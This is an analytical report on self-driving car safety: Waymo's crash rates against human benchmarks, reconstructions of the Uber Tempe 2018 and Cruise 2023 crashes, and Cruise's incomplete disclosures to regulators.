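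Geography probably explains most of that gap. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo's early service was mainly in the crowded city itself, so the local human rate is the fairer comparison. But the 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on using that local rate. With the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported injuries, the reduction would be 64%. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Dividing its share by the same factor of 3.6 would leave about 34 expected crashes in total, and Waymo's three would still be 91% fewer.

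Waymo's benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. A Waymo that collides with a human driver adds one vehicle to the Waymo count, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower figure makes its cars look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as they are.

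### Why other studies give other percentages

Waymo staff developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as in the later data. Peer review makes a basic error in the method less likely, but the paper is not an independent check on the newer figures, because Waymo applies the same method to both.

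Insurance claims provide a second source of data. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline. That baseline came from over 500,000 claims, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. Waymo (2024) reports nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims, where they would have had 26. Both injury claims were still open.

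The IIHS study is the most independent of the three, though it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, which is 68% below human drivers' rate, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

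| Source and outcome | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Waymo, any reported injury | 271.3 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, bodily-injury claims | 25.3 | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues, property-damage claims | 25.3 | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 50.0 | 14 | 75 | 81% |
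| Teoh and colleagues, all police-reportable crashes | 50.0 | 64 | 203 | 68% |

The percentages differ mainly because the studies count different things. A liability claim usually means that someone holds the Waymo responsible, so the insurance study leaves out many crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo. The IIHS total includes those crashes, as well as minor ones without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS reduction is close to Waymo's.

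Results vary widely by city in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. By the method used above for serious crashes, the true rate there could be anywhere from 87% below to almost four times the human rate.

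The 35% figure for San Francisco is based on 25 crashes and probably partly reflects how police there record human crashes. In release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) describes systematic under-reporting of property-damage crashes in California. The IIHS figures are consistent with this, since 53% of police-reported human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If minor human crashes are missing from the records, the recorded human crash rate is too low. For injury crashes, the IIHS data put Waymo 76% below human drivers in San Francisco, though Waymo had only five such crashes there.

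The 68% reduction could also be too favourable to Waymo. To check their judgements, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement elsewhere in the reports. They found them in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of those marked "maybe" and 68% of those marked "yes". Those shares add up to about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted as reportable, although they conclude that their method probably overstates how many crashes reached the police. Applying the same shares to driverless Waymos would raise the count from 64 to about 83 and lower the reduction to 59%. That estimate is pessimistic because an officer can attend a crash without filing a report.

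Jang's results show how such cases could be missed. Among crashes where a report named a police agency, a language model applying a similar test judged 47% too minor to report, almost always because the company's description didn't mention the police. Anyone who relies on these descriptions will miss some of the more serious crashes.

### Deaths

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident* (Reyes, 2026), a law firm's page, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026, all with no one in the Waymo, and describes their causes as unproven.

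- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Waymo was waiting in a line of cars at a traffic light when a speeding vehicle hit another vehicle and pushed it into the Waymo from behind. One person died and seven were injured. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning right and, according to the company, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle struck and killed the rider, and its driver fled, as Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports.
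- **Dallas, August 2026.** A vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Waymo, which had slowed down, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

None of these accounts points to a failure of perception or prediction, but much of the detail comes from Waymo. In the Tempe crash, for example, how sharply the car braked would matter. Under Waymo's counting rules, the first two crashes should be among its three serious ones. If so, other vehicles rear-ended a Waymo in at least two of the three.

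Waymo does not compare its fatality rate with a human one because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data allow a rough comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven by June 2026. Waymo was involved in two. Both are counted here, although other drivers seem to have caused them, because the human figure also includes drivers who were not at fault.

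Two fatal crashes, compared with the six expected at the human rate, is encouraging but not conclusive. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer over the same distance about 6% of the time, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it. The record also does not pass RAND's 275-million-mile test, which requires no deaths. If Dallas remains the last fatal crash, the interval will exclude the human rate at about 400 million miles. Waymo would reach that distance in early 2027 at its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles in three months.

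Waymo cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Because these simulations recreate past human crashes, they provide little evidence about fatal crashes that only an automated car would have.

### Objections to the comparison

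**Average drivers set a low standard.** The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Teoh and colleagues warn that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing today's driving, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The nearest available test is the insurance study, which also compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of them with automatic emergency braking. The reductions were almost the same, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. But drivers of newer cars can also be drunk or distracted. If careful drivers had half the human benchmark's injury rate, an assumption made here for illustration, Waymo's rate would still be 64% below theirs. That is a large margin,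 but it would not satisfy a regulator who wants evidence about competent and careful drivers specifically.

**Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash.** About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS study's police-reportable crashes had no one on board. Among the more severe crashes of driverless cars, Jang found that someone was hurt in 44% of those with an occupied car and 14% of those with an empty one. The share was 66% in human drivers' crashes. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap between automated and human crashes to empty cars. If every Waymo had carried someone and the injury rate had risen in proportion, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82%. Also removing the correction for unreported injuries would lower it to 59%.

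Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82%. The airbag figure shows that most of the improvement comes from fewer severe crashes. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

**An average over all versions can hide a bad one.** Waymo pools every software release since 2020 because smaller samples would be less conclusive. If one flawed release drove 2 million miles with the same injury rate as human drivers, it would add about six injury crashes to a total of 183, and the overall reduction would stay close to 82%. The record is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole but much weaker evidence about the latest update. It also contains little evidence about new conditions such as freeways. Waymo had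 to recall its software in June 2026 over freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

**NHTSA designed the federal reports to find defects, not to calculate crash rates.** Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Some companies had also redacted the whole description. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while the robotaxi company Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "none" finds almost only Waymos. Towing is a poor sign of severity too, because operators often collect a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was, although the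 automated car was usually standing still when the other hit it.

Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report every minor crash. They must report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000, if the automated car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. If another driver causes $500 of damage to a Waymo, the crash may not appear in the data. The rule reduces paperwork and keeps the cases most likely to reveal a defect, but no human crash data follow the same rule, so Waymo has stopped comparing rates for minor crashes. The change should not affect its figures for injuries and airbag deployments.

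**Other companies publish too little to compare.** The order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so the IIHS study lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but no crash rate for either. Jang's method doesn't need mileage because it compares the share of crashes that belong to each type. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as a group as for human drivers. But a company could match that pattern and still crash ten times as often as Waymo. Waymo's results therefore don't support any claim about its competitors. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report monthly mileage, broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising.

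**Some failures involve no crash.** In March 2026 a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a repost of a Verge article. The rates above would not count a death caused by such a delay, or a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo's crash data were not meant to cover such events. Its safety case has separate criteria for cars that obstruct traffic or break traffic laws, but the company does not publish the results.

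## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian detected but not predicted

Reconstructing a single crash can show which part of the system failed, a detail that crash rates such as Waymo's leave out. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

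The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The system reported no faults, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian and did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

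### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | 45 mph |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 45 mph |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 45 mph |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 45 mph |
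| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 45 mph |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | 45 mph |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Car plans to steer around her; 44 mph |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed; 43 mph |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends, alarm sounds; 40 mph |
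| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel; 39 mph |

The car slowed slightly near the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of the woman. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward. That path was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why a walking woman looked stationary

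The software forecast each object's path from its past movement, called its tracking history, and from a goal that depended on its label and location. A vehicle in a lane, for example, normally had the goal of following that lane. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It then had only one position for the object, and nobody can calculate a speed from one position. The result depended on the label and on how long it lasted:

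| Label | Just after the label changed | Once the label had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle in a lane | Usually stationary | Moving along the lane |
| Other | Stationary | Stationary |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal and no history | Possibly crossing, based on measured speed |

The software could have predicted a path across the road only if it had kept labeling the woman as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her movement history, and at every change but the last it then treated her as stationary. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build a new history, it used the goal assigned to that label and predicted that she would move along the left lane instead of across it. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software assigned the "bicycle" a goal despite the missing history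 and predicted that it would be in the car's lane, but by then the car could no longer steer around her.

The pedestrian's positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. The lane widths and timings in the NTSB's report imply that she walked at about 1.7 metres a second, so she moved about 1.7 metres between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before the impact. If she continued in a straight line at that speed, she would be in the car's lane 2.8 seconds later, just before the car arrived. This calculation is the same whether the system classifies her as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. By a rough estimate, the car could have stopped within Uber's braking limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, so a correct prediction at 4.2 seconds would have left about two seconds to spare.

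The NTSB does not say which parts of the software Uber had trained. Classification is usually learned, and engineers should expect a learned classifier to give unstable labels to a person walking beside a bicycle at night. The treatment of tracking history and the missing crossing goal look more like ordinary programming decisions, which a reviewer could have found in the design. The NTSB's account of the missing goal is not entirely consistent. In one passage it says the software did not apply the pedestrian label because there was no crosswalk, but elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not give them a goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk.

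### Braking held back

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. If avoiding a collision required more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not alert her when the second began.

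After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. This concern was reasonable because another vehicle had rear-ended the test car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, although the NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

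Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to save the woman. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, because its braking could increase only slowly. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate, with a quarter of a second for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at less than 20 mph. These speeds are rough calculations from the NTSB's figures, but they suggest that the braking limits mattered as much as the delay.

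The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

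The simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which NTSB says the factory system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car at the same speed, the factory system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the car's speed.

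### The operator as the last safeguard

The operator's job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. Her phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

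The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. People monitor automation poorly and get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A test programme that relies on a human monitor therefore needs other ways to keep that person attentive as its software improves.

About five months before the crash, Uber stopped putting a second employee in its test cars to record unusual events on a laptop. It introduced a simpler tablet and gave the task to the remaining operator, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings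 before the crash.

### The claims Uber would have had to defend

A safety case for these tests would have needed a top claim such as "testing on this route with one operator is acceptably safe". Each design choice would then have had to support a smaller claim:

| Choice | Type | Claim needed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard history when a label changes | Probably ordinary software, using learned labels | Prediction remains reliable when perception changes its mind about an object | A walking person can lose her measured speed repeatedly |
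| Give pedestrians no crossing goal away from crosswalks | Probably ordinary software | The car copes with people who cross elsewhere | Operators met such people routinely |
| Suppress emergency braking | Ordinary software | The operator will respond during the delay | The car gives no alert when the delay begins |
| Switch off Volvo's braking system | Ordinary software and system integration | Uber's system provides equivalent protection | Uber's car brakes less hard, and not at all hard if a collision is unavoidable |
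| Use one operator | Procedure | The operator watches the road and reacts in time | Managers had already caught 18 operators using phones |

The entries in the last column are defeaters, and Uber could have identified all of them before the crash. Its training even included jaywalking pedestrians. The claims also depended on one another. Uber accepted weaknesses in prediction and braking because it expected the operator to intervene, so the operator's inattention removed the protection against both.

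There is no sign that Uber had a safety case at the time of the crash. According to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, had a technical system safety team but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. Eight months after the crash, Uber published a safety report and said it was working on a safety case. In *Uber ATG Safety Report*, Koopman (2018) found nothing in the published material that looked like a formal safety case, and no explanation of how Uber would validate perception beyond road testing and some simulation.

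Uber's driving record could not have shown that its cars were as safe as human drivers. Its fleet had covered the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even if no one had died, that distance would have ruled out only death rates about 500 times the human rate or higher.

### What NTSB concluded

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

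Listing the operator first among the causes is defensible, since she could probably have prevented the crash. But her distraction was a foreseeable failure of a safeguard, so a safety case required Uber to show that the car would remain acceptably safe when an operator was distracted.

The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and evaluate those assessments. It recommended that Arizona require applications with plans for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts review the applications before granting permits. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, with formal processes for finding and controlling risks.

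By then Uber had changed much of the system. Its software now kept an object's history when its label changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road between junctions. Uber removed the braking suppression, let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It also put two people in each car, installed a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and limited tests to 25 mph.

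Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this particular failure, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other pedestrians safely, because the engineers knew the case in advance. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking, but only at speeds up to 25 mph.

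### The framework Uber published afterwards

In June 2019, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop* (Kenner, 2019) still described Uber's safety case as under development. Uber released a framework the following month, Quartz reported in *Uber's launched its safety case for self-driving cars*. The framework started from the claim that Uber's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and used the same five principles, from "proficient" to "trustworthy", that Aurora later adopted.

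If Uber had applied the framework honestly before the crash, several of its assumptions would have been harder to overlook. To argue that the car was proficient, Uber would have had to address pedestrians who cross between junctions. The principle of resilience covers foreseeable misuse, which should include an operator watching a phone. To argue that it was trustworthy, the company would have had to explain why managers rarely checked the camera recordings.

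But the framework could still have missed the problem with tracking history. Perception might pass a test of whether it detects people, since it did detect the woman, and prediction might pass a test on pedestrians whose labels stay the same. To catch the problem, someone would have had to add a claim that prediction works with the labels perception actually produces.

Safety engineers discussed Uber's framework in a mailing-list thread titled *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*. Hunter (2019) noted that it gave only the first layers of the argument, without the supporting strategy or context. Alvery (2019) asked whether it ensured that a normal person could do what the system required of a driver, but suggested that the question might not apply if Uber was writing only about fully autonomous vehicles. In that case, the framework would leave out the human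 driver, the safeguard the Tempe tests had relied on. UL 4600, then in draft, was not expected to give comprehensive guidance on testing either.

Martin (2019) defended the framework's publication as a late but voluntary challenge to other developers, who had mostly released marketing material about safety. That seems fair, although the framework, like Aurora's later version, left out the evidence.

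Aurora later took over ATG, and Uber (2026) now describes its approach as partnering with outside developers. Aurora required itself to complete its safety case before launching driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. According to Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025), Aurora said the case was 99% complete at the end of January 2025. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which claims remained open, because an unsupported claim about changing labels could have been a tiny part of Uber's safety case.

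## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a bus misjudged and a pedestrian dragged

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in September 2021. The service collapsed two years later, after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Just over six months earlier, another Cruise car had driven into the back of a city bus. Neither car had a human operator who could have stepped in, unlike Uber's test car in Tempe.

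### The bus

On 23 March 2023 an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection, pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise car. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software had detected both sections and treated them as connected. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, but the software kept predicting that the front section was driving forward and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late and hit it at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, but nobody was hurt.

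Connecting the two sections makes sense in a turn, when the rear of a bus follows the front. Cruise's software went wrong by giving a guess about the hidden section more weight than the movement of the visible one. The company's prediction software was a deep-learning model by October at the latest, but Cruise does not say in the recall report whether the model had learned the connection between the sections or engineers had written it by hand. Waymo's cars later misjudged another jointed combination, a pickup truck being towed.

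Cruise had introduced the flaw in a software release on 12 January. It updated all 300 affected systems on 25 March, two days after the crash, and then filed the recall. The company says its tests of the update indicated that this specific problem would not recur, but it does not describe the tests. It also says that simulations of the old software rarely produced a similar crash, even under very similar conditions. That suggests the flaw rarely caused crashes, but it also makes the fix harder to test, because only the few variations of the scenario in which the old software crashed can show much about whether the new software fixes the problem.

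Cruise also pointed out that its cars had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But some of those miles were driven before January, when the flaw did not yet exist.

### The October crash, second by second

Cruise (2024) published two reports on the October crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes. Cruise redacted much of the technical report, but the sequence of events is clear. In the table, time zero is when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

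| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph | 17.6 mph |
| By −1.9 | Cruise's software begins to lose track of her | – |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
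| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | – |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to the resistance of her body | – |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop | – |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having reached 7.7 mph while dragging her | 0 |

The pedestrian had crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal and paused in front of the Nissan, whose driver later fled. Cruise's software correctly identified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths showed a possible collision. But the planning software checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her, or for where she might then land. The Cruise car sped up slightly after the Nissan hit her.

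Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had started to brake at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her, which means within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan hitting her. Human drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so a few quick ones might have stopped in time, but most would not. Exponent also writes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first impact. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because software that braked within a second of the first impact would have had more than a second to spare. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) takes the stricter view that the car had several possible ways to avoid hitting her.

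### Why the car moved again

After an impact, Cruise's collision detection software estimated where the car had been hit and responded accordingly. It based the estimate on the object's last position recorded by the tracking software. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over in the outermost lane.

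The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a proper stopping place. A correct map might have kept the car still despite the first error.

Better pedestrian recognition alone would not have changed the car's response, because the collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. To respond correctly, the software had to locate the pedestrian. Once she was under the car, her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on its left side. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

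The car stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone much further. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues that the cars were programmed to drive for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a safe place to stop, according to Quinn Emanuel.

Several kinds of failure therefore contributed. Prediction was learned software, and perception probably was too, at least in large part. The collision detection software looks more like ordinary code, with thresholds and severity levels, although the redactions make that uncertain. The map contained a data error. The decision to let the car move before anyone had checked the scene was procedural.

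### Pulling over as a safety measure

Cruise had good reason to make its cars pull over, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a low-risk state such as a stop at the side of the road, when the automated system fails. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) attributes the dragging to a manoeuvre designed to enhance safety.

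A safety case can miss this hazard if its analysis stops at the collision. Waymo's published collision-avoidance tests, for example, measure whether the car crashes and how likely the impact is to cause serious injury. A car that hit a pedestrian gently and then dragged her could do well on such a test. Other parts of the safety case may cover what happens after a fault, but a fault is a different problem from a collision. Cruise ranked its "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive. On 2 October the danger was that the car could still drive perfectly well after hitting the pedestrian.

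Cruise's software could keep the car stopped after a crash, but that decision depended on the same tracking that had just failed. The tracking failure contributed to both the late braking and the wrong response afterwards, so it was a common-cause failure.

This problem particularly affects post-crash software because crashes are more likely when perception has failed. In an invented example, a car has 10,000 close encounters with pedestrians and loses track of the person in 100 of them. It hits someone in 10 of those 100 encounters and in 10 of the other 9,900. Tracking fails in 1% of the encounters but in half of the collisions. Engineers who tested the post-crash response only with accurate tracks would greatly overestimate its reliability.

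A stronger argument would include the claim that, after any contact, the car stays still unless it has positive evidence that nobody is under or touching it. Cruise's design required evidence of a serious collision before the car would stay still. Reversing that rule would leave some cars blocking traffic after minor scrapes, but that is usually much less harmful than moving a car with someone trapped under it. If the sensors can't provide the evidence, a person has to. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise had remote staff, but the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, too short a time for them to respond.

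### How rare was the defect?

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed a month after the crash, estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance would be between 5% and 39%. The crash is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it fits the higher rate better.

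Even the lower rate matters for a single defect. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If every recurrence seriously injured someone, this defect alone would cause serious crashes at 5% to 48% of the human rate from all causes. The comparison is rough because Cruise counted collisions with a *risk* of serious injury and drove on a different mix of roads.

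The recall covered 950 systems. Cruise said its update to the collision detection software would have kept the car still on 2 October, which would have avoided the dragging. Cruise did not claim that the update would have prevented the first impact.

### What Cruise told regulators

A Cruise engineering director worked out from remote assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had this information before the company met regulators that day. Some remote assistance staff may have noticed the movement as it happened, but investigators could not confirm their accounts.

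Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Staff told journalists that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, and kept saying this after senior managers had learned otherwise. Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

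| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video stalled and stopped at the impact. Nobody mentioned the dragging. | 3 October |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The two sides dispute how much of the video Cruise showed. Nobody mentioned the dragging. | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A Cruise employee described the crash by phone without mentioning the dragging. | 19 October |
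| City transport, police and fire officials | Cruise played the full video several times and confirmed the movement when they asked. | Shown in full on 3 October |

The California DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the car's later movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played, or tried to play, the full version over a poor internet connection, but a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. A CPUC analyst stated under oath that the employee had told her the car stopped immediately (CPUC, 2023). She also said he had not offered her a video, which he disputes.

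NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report and its ten-day report, where it said there were no updates. A paralegal prepared both, and nobody senior reviewed the second. Cruise included the dragging only in its 30-day report, after General Motors pressed for it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve every such report.

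Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm read over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for something much more serious than the firm had found, a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

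### Learning from incidents

Because no company can list every hazard in advance, a safety case for driverless cars needs a claim that the operator will learn from incidents and fix the problems they reveal. The first step went well at Cruise, where the car saved the data and engineers had presented a detailed analysis of its movements by noon on 3 October.

The safety and engineering teams then asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". Driverless cars with the same collision software stayed on the road for another three weeks. The overall record was weak evidence for keeping them there, because it gave little information about how the cars behaved with a person underneath them.

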